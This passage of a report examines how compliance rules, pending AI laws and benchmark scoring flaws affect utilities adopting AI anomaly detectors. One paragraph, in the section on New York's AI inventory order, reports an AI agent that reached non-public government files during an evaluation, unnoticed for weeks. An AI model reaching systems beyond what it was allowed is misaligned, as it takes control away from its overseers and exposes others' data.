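All 22 also described audit preparation as very time-consuming. One consultant recalled a company that spent "a good 2000 hours" gathering evidence, and 16 participants described utilities that pull people off operations and maintenance to do it. Ten thought the effort was out of proportion to its security value. FERC estimates the industry's annual burden at 833,369 hours and about $64 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension*, a summary of a FERC notice. One more covered system would add little to that total, but the same few people would have to do the work.

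Fourteen participants objected that the standards tolerate no misses. One said that "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant." He was talking about patches and configuration changes, where a utility handles thousands of items and must report each one it overlooks. An imperfect AI detector can still comply, because no CIP standard sets a detection rate. But the utility could violate the standards by, for example, failing to log one of the detector's updates or to revoke a vendor engineer's access.

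Participants were also worried about auditors. Sixteen described auditors with IT backgrounds who lacked essential knowledge of OT, so utilities had to use audit time to teach them. Seventeen pointed out that newer standards specify an outcome and leave the method to the utility. Six of them thought this made audits longer and more exhausting, because the utility and the auditor can interpret the same sentence differently. Auditors who have trouble understanding relays will probably have more trouble evaluating an AI detector such as an autoencoder. A signature that matched a known attack is much easier to present as evidence than an autoencoder's output.

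Small utilities are the least equipped to fit an AI detector into the rules. Seven participants said that flexible standards suit large companies, which have staff to design their own solutions, while small ones want step-by-step instructions. No such instructions exist for an AI detector. A small utility could reasonably wait until a larger one has taken the same product through an audit.

Six participants in the study complained about vague terms, and one predicted arguments over the new duty to look for anomalous traffic. He saw a gap between "what anomalous means to you, what it means to me" and what it means to each vendor. The drafting team has since said the word covers unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined traffic. That definition is broad enough to include traffic from a technician's new laptop, and auditors are not bound by it.

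The researchers studied the regulation and did not investigate AI adoption, so the links drawn here between their findings and AI detectors are inferences. Most participants had implemented the rules, which probably skews their answers toward complaints about burden. One author works at Dragos, which sells OT security monitoring. The researchers describe the findings as illustrative. Still, 17 participants considered financial penalties essential and 12 thought current ones too weak to deter everyone, so participants were not simply asking for fewer rules.

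### CIP-015 and the pressure to monitor

These standards make a detector more work to run, but another will soon require utilities to have some form of detection. For years NERC CIP focused on the boundary of the protected network. FERC concluded in 2023 that an attacker who got past the boundary, or who used a trusted vendor's account, could move between devices undetected, and it ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring inside the network. FERC approved that standard in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), also known as Order No. 907, and told NERC to extend it.

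The core of NERC's *CIP-015-1* is short. A utility must:

- collect data on network activity, choosing the collection points according to risk
- use at least one method to detect anomalous activity in that data
- evaluate what it detects and decide on further action
- keep the data on anomalies until that action is complete, and protect it from tampering

The operator must also keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years. The extended version, CIP-015-2, adds systems outside the perimeter that control electronic and physical access. FERC approved it on 10 August 2026, but no new obligation took effect that day. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* gives the compliance dates. In every phase, medium-impact systems are covered only if computers outside the protected network can reach them over a routable, two-way connection.

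| Date | Monitoring must cover |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | High-impact systems, and medium-impact systems at control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems associated with those at control centres; CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | Medium-impact systems elsewhere, such as substations |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems associated with those |

The hypothetical utility therefore has until October 2030 to comply with CIP-015 at its six medium-impact substations. Its existing AI detector would not meet the standard, even if it ran in all 40 substations, because CIP-015 requires detection from network data and the detector reads temperatures, loads and voltages.

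A utility could also comply without AI. NERC's drafting team deliberately avoided prescribing a technology. It accepts products that learn normal traffic and flag departures from it, and notes that some of them use machine learning. It also describes signatures, rules for known attacker behaviour, searches for traces of past intrusions and checks for misused protocols. A utility that distrusts learned models can buy a signature-based product if its signatures cover industrial protocols.

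CIP-015 is likely to bring learned models into more substations, because many of the products available to utilities that must buy network monitoring include them. The drafting team also tried to calm some fears about audits. It lists high false alarm rates before tuning as a known limitation of these systems, and it considers switching off alerts during planned maintenance a sign of a mature programme and no cause for a violation. The document containing these opinions is non-binding, so an auditor could disagree.

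CIP-015-1 also gives utilities a reason to prefer detectors that flag less activity. Utilities must evaluate each anomaly and keep its data, so a more sensitive model creates more compliance work. The standard refers to activity "determined to be anomalous by the Responsible Entity", meaning the utility decides what counts, and a cautious compliance team may be tempted to define the term narrowly.

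Getting network data to a detector can also be difficult. Installing a test access point, a device that copies all traffic from a cable, usually requires an outage. Copying traffic from a port on an existing switch does not, but it adds load to the switch and may lose some packets. Summary records of which addresses exchanged data suit remote sites with slow links, but they omit the content of the messages, so a model that needs to read commands to relays can't use them. The standard does not require monitoring of serial lines, which many older substation devices still use, so the oldest equipment may stay unmonitored.

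Several of Sahin and colleagues' participants noted that CIP-015 took about a year to write, while a typical standard takes several years. One participant, who had worked as an auditor, implementer and drafter, expected its impact to be "pretty substantial" and doubted that people understood it yet. A utility with a limited budget can reasonably spend on the monitoring that the law will require before spending on AI, which is optional, though in a survey this choice would look like caution about AI.

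### Europe and Australia

Other jurisdictions use broader duties and fewer device-level checklists. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers electricity, gas and water companies and requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures in areas such as incident handling, supply chains and access control. Management has to approve the measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive's preamble encourages the use of AI to detect attacks. NIS2 has no equivalent of the five-item baseline, though each member state writes its own law and some are more detailed.

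Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI) also covers electricity, gas and water. Most operators under it need a written risk management programme that minimises serious risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". They must follow a recognised cybersecurity framework chosen from a list, and their boards must approve an annual report.

Under either regime, the hypothetical utility would spend less time proving that its detector's ports and patches match a record. It would still have to treat the detector's vendor as a supply-chain risk, and its general duty to manage change would arguably cover a silent model update, even though there is no form for recording one. It would also be less certain that it complied. An American utility can check its detector against a list before the auditor arrives, while a European one has to persuade a regulator that its measures were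 proportionate, possibly after an incident. Laws aimed at AI itself add further requirements. For example, Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* describes New York's order that 12 utilities report every AI use.

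## Preparing for AI laws that are new or still pending

A compliance team can estimate the cost of meeting the NERC CIP standards because auditors have applied them for years. The cost of complying with AI laws is harder to estimate. Some of these laws exist but do not apply yet, some have unclear scope, and others are still only at the inquiry stage.

A utility can budget for a known cost, such as storing a detector's logs for six months, even though that cost makes the detector less valuable. Uncertainty about future costs, such as those that would follow if a regulator later classed the detector as high-risk, can be a reason to postpone buying even a good one.

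The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to those it classes as high-risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the Act covers any provider that places AI on the EU market, including companies outside Europe. An American vendor with European customers may therefore build one product that complies with the Act and sell it in the United States too.

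### When a detector counts as high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a utility's AI system is high-risk under this entry depends largely on what counts as a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's preamble, the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked extending the high-risk label too far.

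The provider, usually the vendor, determines the intended purpose. One vendor might sell a transformer monitor as a way to cut maintenance costs, and another might sell much the same software as protection against transformer fires. Only the second has clearly declared a safety purpose. Under the other ground, a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, however it is marketed, which limits how much a vendor can gain from careful wording.

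The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the category further. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the utility must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive on resilience. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at a transmission company and unregulated at a small water company. Utilities do not have to tell vendors whether they have this status. They can ask for high-risk compliance in the tender documents, so a vendor may have to guess how many customers will want a compliant version before deciding to build one.

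The guidelines do not settle the matter because they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026). The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026. It published the draft guidelines in May, about two months before lawmakers adopted the new definition of a safety component.

### An intrusion detector, a failure detector and a product that does both

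Intrusion detectors have the clearest status under the Act. Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components and gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of what does count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies the exclusion to a system that watches grid communication networks for intrusions, because the system serves only cybersecurity, alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the grid.

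A small doubt remains because a recital explains a law but is not a rule, and the new definition, which is a rule, does not mention cybersecurity. A lawyer could argue that an intrusion detector's failure endangers people if it lets an attacker open breakers. The Commission's example is good evidence that regulators would reject this argument, but a court could still accept it.

Failure detectors are harder to classify. The Commission excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because the tool does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work without it. A model that predicts transformer failures looks similar, since the protective relays will trip whether or not the model works. But one of the six safety functions listed in McCann FitzGerald's summary of the guidelines is detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise physical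 integrity if ignored, which is a fair description of what the model does.

The most difficult examples concern detectors that look for anomalies in grid operating data:

- The Commission treats as high-risk a system that detects such anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown.
- It treats as not high-risk a system that detects such anomalies so that a human operator can check them, because this only enriches the operator's decision.
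- It also leaves out a system that warns the control centre of a likely outage so that staff can switch loads, because the warning is one precaution among several.

One way to reconcile the two examples is to ask what else protects the equipment. A system would be high-risk if staff rely on its output for a critical decision and little else would catch an error, but not if the output is one safeguard among many. The Commission does not draw this distinction, however, and does not mention other safeguards in its high-risk example. The oil-temperature detector from the earlier sections fits both examples, because it raises an alarm, a person checks it, and that person may then shut down a transformer.

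A product that detects both intrusions and failures does not serve cybersecurity alone, so its classification depends on its failure detection. The same is true of detectors that check process readings for signs of an attack, because by design they also react to broken sensors.

| Detector (for a utility that is a critical entity) | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors network traffic and alerts security staff | Not high-risk | Used solely for cybersecurity |
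| Predicts transformer failures months ahead, for maintenance planning | Probably not high-risk | Relays protect the transformer independently |
| Flags abnormal oil temperature to control-room staff, who may shut the transformer down | Unclear | Resembles examples on both sides |
| Detects intrusions and equipment failures in one product | Depends on the failure half | No longer solely for cybersecurity |
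| Opens a breaker by itself to prevent damage | Very probably high-risk | Directly performs a safety function |

A vendor could avoid much of this by stating in the manual that its product is for cybersecurity only. If the utility then uses the product to decide when to shut transformers down, the utility may become the provider. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on all the provider's duties. The Omnibus obliges the original vendor to help in such cases by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor has good reason to put that statement in its standard contract, where a utility's engineers may never read it.

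### What the vendor and the utility would have to do

If a detector is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, which is the company that uses the system. A utility that builds its own detector has both sets of duties.

| Subject | Vendor, as provider | Utility, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the detector so that it records relevant events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
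| Human oversight | Design it so that a person can interpret, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Data | Use training and test data that meet quality criteria | Make sure the input data it controls suits the purpose |
| Operation | Supply instructions and track performance after sale | Follow the instructions, monitor the detector and report risks to the vendor |

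The six-month rule is easy to meet. The hypothetical utility's 40 substations would generate about 10.5 million scores in six months. Even at a generous kilobyte each, the scores would take up about 10.5 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Oversight is harder because it takes up the time of control-room staff. They have to understand the detector's limits, and the Act specifically requires vendors to design for people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

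The vendor must also assess whether its system meets the requirements before selling it. It can do this itself for systems used in critical infrastructure. The Omnibus confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can require an outside assessor.

Critical infrastructure gets two further exemptions. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when a company uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them, and Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Both articles exclude the infrastructure entry in Annex III. Neither exemption changes much for a detector, since an alarm about a transformer rarely leads to a decision about an individual. The vendor must still make the output interpretable for the utility's staff.

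A utility can estimate the burden of most of these duties in advance, but it is harder for a vendor to know how well its detector has to perform. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and it relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies, to define such terms in practice. A vendor that follows these standards is presumed to comply. The standards were late, and Cooley says this created genuine legal uncertainty about how companies could demonstrate compliance. A vendor whose detector catches 87% of attacks has no official figure to compare that rate with.

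### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety legislation, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the preamble are missing standards, missing national authorities, and a risk that implementation costs would rise significantly if the original date stayed.

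The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. If a utility puts a high-risk detector into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, and according to the preamble, one lawfully installed unit is enough for the vendor to keep supplying others of the same design. A European utility that installed a detector at six of its 40 substations in 2027 could apparently extend it to the other 34 in 2028 without new duties. However, systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this could include those used by a city-owned water department.

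The exemption therefore gives utilities a reason to buy sooner. However, retraining may end the exemption, because the Omnibus does not specify whether new model weights count as a significant design change. A monthly update on the same kind of data probably does not, while a new network that reads different sensors probably does, but many updates fall between these two cases. A utility could freeze its model to keep the exemption, but the model would become less accurate.

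### New York, Arizona and Washington

State utility regulators in the United States have begun by requesting information, and the New York State Public Service Commission issued the broadest request on 17 September 2026. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators think the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

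According to Ampyx Cyber, the 12 named electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, had to file two reports by 16 November. The first covers every AI system in their operations, its objective and the level of human oversight. The second covers the policies that govern their AI, including those on testing before deployment and the ability to override it. The commission will review those policies against each utility's existing obligation to provide safe and reliable service. The order does not ban any use of AI or require approval for it.

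The filings are too recent to have changed any rules, and the next steps are undecided. The official who presented the order called it "step zero" and intended to propose that utilities update the inventory as new uses emerge. The commission's chair said utilities would file reports twice a year, although the order's text requires only the two initial filings. A New York utility choosing a detector today will have to describe it, but does not know whether the commission will later set conditions on it.

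A complete inventory will be difficult to compile because a utility may not know about AI that staff use without permission or that vendors build into other products. An inventory can also go out of date. Ampyx Cyber illustrates this with an OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal during an internal evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access about eight weeks later. The case has little bearing on detectors, because an agent that operates on the internet is very different from an autoencoder that monitors oil temperatures. It is more relevant to utilities' office assistants, which vendors may change without notice.

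Arizona is at an earlier stage. Lea Márquez Peterson, a member of the state's utility commission, opened an inquiry in March 2026 into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and plant operations. Arizona Public Service, an electric utility, responded in April, and the commission scheduled a workshop for 21 October with four utilities and the industry's research institute, EPRI. So far, utilities have had to do little beyond answering the inquiry.

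Federal policy makes it less certain that state AI rules will last. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's order is probably a less obvious target than an AI statute, because the commission is using its ordinary authority over utilities. But a utility that operates in several states has to plan for the possibility that state rules may multiply or disappear.

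### What it costs to wait for the rules

A calculation can show when uncertainty about future AI rules justifies waiting. Suppose a detector saves a utility $1 million a year by preventing failures and speeding up response. If the utility deploys it now, there is a 40% chance that later rules will require $3 million of rework, such as new logging, new documentation and a replacement model. If the utility waits two years, it will know the rules and can buy a detector that complies.

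Deploying now carries an expected rework cost of 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million. Waiting costs two years of benefit, or $2.0 million. Deploying now is better by $0.8 million on average. If the detector is worth only $0.4 million a year, waiting costs $0.8 million, which is less than $1.2 million, and the utility should wait. In general, it should deploy now if

$$p \times R < b \times T$$

where $p$ is the chance of rework, $R$ its cost, $b$ the yearly benefit and $T$ the length of the wait in years. With these figures the answer changes at a benefit of $0.6 million a year.

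| Case | Expected rework | Benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector worth $1.0m a year | $1.2m | $2.0m | Deploy now |
| Detector worth $0.4m a year | $1.2m | $0.8m | Wait |
| Worth $1.0m a year, with $0.4m a year of known compliance work | $1.2m | $1.2m | Tie |
| Worth $0.4m a year, but a compliant replacement costs $1.5m | $0.6m | $0.8m | Deploy now |
| Worth $0.4m a year, and lawmakers postpone the rules by 16 months | $1.2m | $1.3m | Deploy now |

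In the third case, known compliance work reduces each year's net benefit to $0.6 million, so less uncertainty is enough to make waiting the better choice. The compliance work alone is not a reason to wait, because the utility will have to do it whenever it deploys.

A utility can limit its losses by keeping the option to replace a system. It doesn't have to spend $3 million making an old detector comply with a new law if it can switch that detector off and buy a compliant one for half the price. Short contracts and a right to cancel if the law changes also limit losses. These options reduce the cost of legal uncertainty even when the utility can't learn anything more about the law.

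The last case uses the EU's delay. A utility waiting for the rules due in August 2026 would have had to wait another 16 months, for a total of three years and four months instead of two years. Over that time it would forgo $1.3 million of benefit from the $0.4 million detector. Waiting is worthwhile only if the rules arrive on time, and the EU has a poor record on that.

The 40% is made up, and a real utility would have to guess its own figure. The classification rules suggest that this guess should vary widely by product. An EU utility might use 5% for an intrusion detector that only reads network traffic, which makes the expected rework cost $150,000. It could use a far higher figure for a detector that supports shutdown decisions.

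The calculation also assumes that every dollar matters equally, but managers may not see it that way. Compared with waiting, deploying now leaves the utility $2 million better off in six cases out of ten and $1 million worse off in the other four. The $1 million loss would come with a rework bill that a regulator might not let the utility pass on to its customers, and somebody would have to explain it. The benefit lost by waiting would not appear in any accounts. A manager can therefore sensibly choose to wait even though deploying now is better on average, and may cite regulatory uncertainty as the reason.

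### Whether pending law slows adoption

It is plausible that pending AI law discourages utilities, and the best evidence comes from the EU's lawmakers. In the Omnibus, they concede that late standards had made the compliance burden heavier than expected and that unclear definitions risked extending the high-risk category further than was justified. They thought the problem serious enough to change a law that was about to apply. But these statements concern the compliance burden and legal clarity across every industry, and they don't show whether any utility postponed a detector. Cooley also reports that industry was among those that raised concerns about the timetable, and companies that want a delay benefit from describing the uncertainty as severe.

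Evidence from utilities is more limited. Compliance was not among the leading obstacles in Cisco's survey, and the survey's compliance option did not separate existing rules from pending ones. The timing also makes a large effect from new or pending rules less likely. When Georgetown's researchers found little AI in operational technology in 2024, none of the AI Act's duties applied yet and New York's order was two years away.

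Pending law is also a poor explanation for hesitation over intrusion detectors, because the cybersecurity exclusion has been part of the AI Act since 2024. A European utility that puts off a network monitor for fear of high-risk duties has probably misread the Act, although the law's complexity could contribute to such mistakes, especially at a small utility without a specialist lawyer. Pending law better explains hesitation over failure detectors and combined products, where even a careful lawyer could not say confidently whether those duties apply.

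However, clear rules can also speed adoption. Christopher's survey gave some support to this for security technology in general, and CIP-015 is likely to have that effect on network monitoring. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to buy a detector, so it can't speed adoption in the same way, but it could remove a reason for hesitation. The Commission's plain example of a cybersecurity monitor that is not high-risk already does this for one kind of product. The same clarity for detectors that support shutdown decisions would help utilities even if the duties applied, because they could then budget for them.

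European purchases over the next year could be a better test. If uncertainty is holding utilities back, orders for failure detectors should stay low until the standards and final guidelines are out, and then rise. If utilities care more about avoiding the duties, orders should bunch up before 2 December 2027, while new systems can still qualify for the exemption. If orders for intrusion detectors and failure detectors follow a similar pattern throughout the period, that would suggest the law has little influence, since only failure detectors face a real chance of high-risk duties.

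## Testing whether a detector raises too many false alarms

Neither the NERC CIP standards nor the EU's AI Act sets a limit on false alarms, so a utility has to decide how many its staff can handle and then find out whether a detector stays under that number. A vendor's accuracy score is little help because it depends heavily on how common attacks were in the test data, and attacks are extremely rare at a working substation.

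### What a 0.1% false-positive rate produces

The hypothetical utility scores 40 substations every minute, which makes about 21 million scores a year. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal minutes, it raises about 21,000 false alarms a year, or 58 a day. Suppose one real intrusion happens that year and lasts an hour, and the detector flags 90% of its minutes. That adds 54 true alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

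$$\frac{54}{54 + 21{,}024} \approx 0.0026$$

or about one in 390.

This detector correctly classifies 99.9% of normal minutes, but nearly all its alarms are false because intrusions take up only 60 of the year's 21 million minutes. That share is the base rate, which people tend to overlook when they judge a detector by its error rates alone. Catching every minute of the intrusion would add only six true alarms, so at this base rate, lowering the false-positive rate improves the odds that an alarm is real far more than raising the detection rate does.

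Checking 58 alarms a day at ten minutes each takes almost ten hours of staff time. People who have closed thousands of false alarms may close the next one without looking, which is known as alert fatigue. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes false positives and alert fatigue as problems in practice, citing earlier research.

A utility that can tolerate one false alarm a week across all 40 substations needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 403,200, or about 0.00025%, which is 400 times lower than 0.1%. The usual ways of setting a threshold produce far more false alarms than that. If the utility put the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training error, one of the methods described earlier, it would get about 2,880 false alarms a day.

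A quoted false-alarm rate may also apply to one sensor, not the whole system. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), a study of water networks, tested each sensor separately at a nominal 5% rate and found a much higher rate for the network. With 40 independent sensors, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a given minute is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

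### Grouping alarms, and the delay it causes

Control-room staff would treat ten flagged minutes in a row as one problem. Suppose the software combines them into one alarm, and every false alarm lasts exactly ten minutes. The 21,024 flagged minutes become about 2,100 alarms, just under six a day. The intrusion also becomes a single alarm, so only about one alarm in 2,100 is real. Staff have a tenth as many alarms to check, but each is less likely to be real than a flagged minute was.

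A stricter rule raises an alarm only after several flagged minutes in a row. The table assumes that the detector misses 10% of the intrusion's minutes at random and that the software ignores short gaps when it groups alarms.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the one-hour intrusion | Average delay if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every flagged minute | 21,024 | Nearly 100% | 1 minute |
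| One alarm for each run of flagged minutes | 2,102 | Nearly 100% | 1 minute |
| Alarm after 3 flagged minutes in a row | 2,102 | Nearly 100% | 4 minutes |
| Alarm after 15 flagged minutes in a row | 0 | 83% | 29 minutes |

The three-minute rule removes no false alarms here, because every one lasts longer than three minutes. If false flags were independent, like coin tosses, three in a row would happen about once in 50 years. They rarely are, because cold oil stays cold for hours. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of finding hidden computing loads from electricity meters, makes the same objection to accumulating evidence over time. Accumulating evidence helps only if false positives are independent and their rate is known, and the meter data showed neither.

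GeCo, the detector that Wolsing and colleagues built, uses a method called a cumulative sum. At each reading, it subtracts a fixed allowance for normal error from the prediction error and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.3 and a limit of 1.4, a single error of 0.9 adds 0.6 to the total, which raises no alarm and falls back to zero over the next few readings if their errors are small. A steady error of 0.8 adds 0.5 each time and passes the limit on the third reading, while a steady error of 0.4 takes 15 readings. The method can therefore catch small, persistent deviations that a threshold on single readings would miss, but only after a delay.

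*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a detector that waits for sustained evidence, and suggests that slow industrial processes can tolerate the delay. Switching attacks on a grid are faster. One simulated attack in the Sherlock dataset, discussed below, sends commands to open breakers every three seconds and lasts about three minutes. An alarm after four minutes would help staff restore power but would not prevent the outage.

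### Why published scores look so good

Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so researchers use testbeds. The best known is SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. Its operators ran it normally for seven days and then attacked it repeatedly over four more. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks make up 12.33% of the test data.

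That proportion alone greatly changes the F1 score. A detector that flags 90% of attack moments and 0.1% of normal ones would get an F1 of 0.94 on SWaT but only 0.005 at the hypothetical utility. Newer work still has this problem. *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses a stricter scoring method than many earlier papers, but about a fifth of its SWaT test set is attacks (546 attack windows and 2,080 normal ones).

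One of SWaT's attacks lasts ten hours and accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total attack time, so a detector can get a respectable score by catching that attack and little else. Some labels are also wrong, because a few attacks didn't have their intended effect.

Tests on other datasets are easier because the training data includes attacks. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used recording from a miniature gas pipeline, in which 22% of the samples are attacks. Researchers usually shuffle it and train on 80%, so the detector trains on about 48,000 attack samples, including samples of the attacks it will be tested on. A classifier trained this way caught 98.7% of attack samples. With 5,000 attack samples in training, it caught about 44%, and a real utility is unlikely to have even five.

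#### Point adjustment

The scoring rule can distort results even more than the data can. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one moment of an attack gets credit for detecting every moment of it. The reasoning is sensible, since one alarm may be enough for staff to act. But false alarms still count one moment at a time, so a detector gets a great deal of credit for flagging a long attack just once.

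Consider a "detector" that ignores the plant and flags one second in every thousand at random. During a one-hour attack it has 3,600 chances, so the probability that it flags at least one second is

$$1 - 0.999^{3600} \approx 0.97$$

and point adjustment then credits it with all 3,600. If every SWaT attack lasted an hour, this useless detector would get an F1 of about 0.98.

When Kim and colleagues ran the experiment with random scores, they got an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT with point adjustment, better than all seven published methods in the comparison, the best of which got 0.935. Without point adjustment, the random scores got only 0.216. The researchers also tested an untrained neural network, which got 0.789 on SWaT without point adjustment, ahead of five of the seven trained methods. All these figures use the threshold that gave the best score on the test data, which a utility could not know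 in advance.

The rule's effect depends on how long the attacks last and what share of the data they make up. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a worked example in which the rule raises a single detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

Researchers have proposed several replacements. Kim and colleagues suggest giving full credit only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of an attack. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each attack once, whatever its length, and gives no credit for an alarm that arrives after a set delay. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts the score that a random detector would get:

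$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{random score}}$$

This rescaling changes the best method's point-adjusted score in Kim's SWaT figures from 0.935 to −1.1, which is worse than chance. Without point adjustment, the same method's score changes from 0.81 to 0.76, so it had learned something useful that the original scoring hid.

The replacement measures are better, but a vendor can still inflate its score on some of them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on six general benchmarks. With one attempt, a random detector rarely scored close to the best real one. When Lyu reported the best of three random attempts using one popular measure, affiliation-F1, the random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series. Scores on measures based on precision,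 the share of alarms that are real, barely changed. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions of the detector the vendor tried before choosing the one it advertises.

The choice of measure also affects which product looks best. Lenz and colleagues compared ways of preparing process data for one type of detector and found that the best way depended on the measure. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* concludes that buyers should ask which measure the vendor tuned the detector for.

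### What happens when researchers count alarms

Counting continuous alarms, as control-room staff would, is more useful. Wolsing and colleagues did this for GeCo and five other detectors on four datasets. In *Sherlock*, Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025) then tested five of the six on a simulated power grid. They ran the simulation for 12 hours, speeding up supply and demand to cover a week of grid behaviour, and attacked it 18 times.

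| Detector | Method | SWaT: attacks caught | SWaT: false alarms | Simulated grid: attacks caught | Simulated grid: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | Learns an equation for each sensor | 86% | 4 | 15 of 18 | 94 |
| SIMPLE | Checks limits, changes and distributions | 75% | 18 | 16 of 18 | 33 |
| Seq2SeqNN | Neural network that predicts the next readings | 75% | 36 | 7 of 18 | 10 |
| Invariant | Learns rules that should always hold | 86% | 182 | 0 of 18 | 1 |
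| PASAD | Measures drift from the training signal | 44% | 14 | 0 of 18 | 1 |

Of the five detectors tested on the grid, the two that raised only one false alarm each were the worst, because those alarms lasted for most of the test. So tests should measure the total length of false alarms as well as count them.

GeCo raised four false alarms on SWaT, which is excellent by the field's standards. But the test data cover only about five days at one small plant, so the rate is about 0.8 a day. At that rate, 40 sites would produce about 31 false alarms a day. GeCo had no false alarms on two of the other datasets, which suggests that some plants are much easier than others. Two of its settings were also chosen separately for each dataset, which depends on having test data.

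The grid results are worse than they look because Wagner and colleagues made the test easier by first removing the measurements that maintenance and switching had changed substantially. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in a real deployment, where such changes may eventually affect every measurement. Even after this filtering, ordinary events such as maintenance caused all 33 of SIMPLE's false alarms and 30 of GeCo's. The team includes GeCo's main inventor, so it had no obvious reason to make the detector look bad.

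*On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) reports that combining detectors can improve detection while reducing false positives. If the hypothetical utility ran two detectors with independent errors and required both to agree before raising an alarm, a 0.1% false alarm rate for each would become 0.0001% for the pair. That would mean 21 false alarms a year, which meets the target of one a week, and the pair would still flag 81% of the intrusion's minutes. But if both detectors react to the same maintenance work, they will share many false alarms. A network detector and a process detector would probably share fewer mistakes than two process detectors.

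Changing the scoring method can also make an unusable detector look ready. *INVARLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to extract physical rules from plant documents, reports a false-positive rate of 4.10% and an F1 of 0.29 on SWaT when it scores every sample. When it instead counts whole attacks and excuses alarms just after an attack ends, it reports no false positives and 81% of attacks caught. Both adjustments have a reasonable basis, since a plant takes time to settle, but they depend on knowing when the attacks happened, which control room operators would not know. At a false-positive rate of 4.10%, those operators would have about 2,400 falsely flagged minutes a day across 40 substations.

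### Drift

A detector that passes its test in September may fail in January because of drift, the loss of accuracy when the plant or its data change after training. Suppose the utility trained its oil-temperature detector in summer. On a freezing morning the load is 1.2 as usual, but the oil is at −0.3 on the rescaled measure, and the network returns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The score is 0.09 + 0.49 + 0 = 0.58, above the threshold of 0.5. If the cold lasts three hours at all 40 substations, the detector flags 7,200 of that day's 57,600 minutes of readings. Its false-positive rate for the day is 12.5%, compared with 0.1% in the trial.

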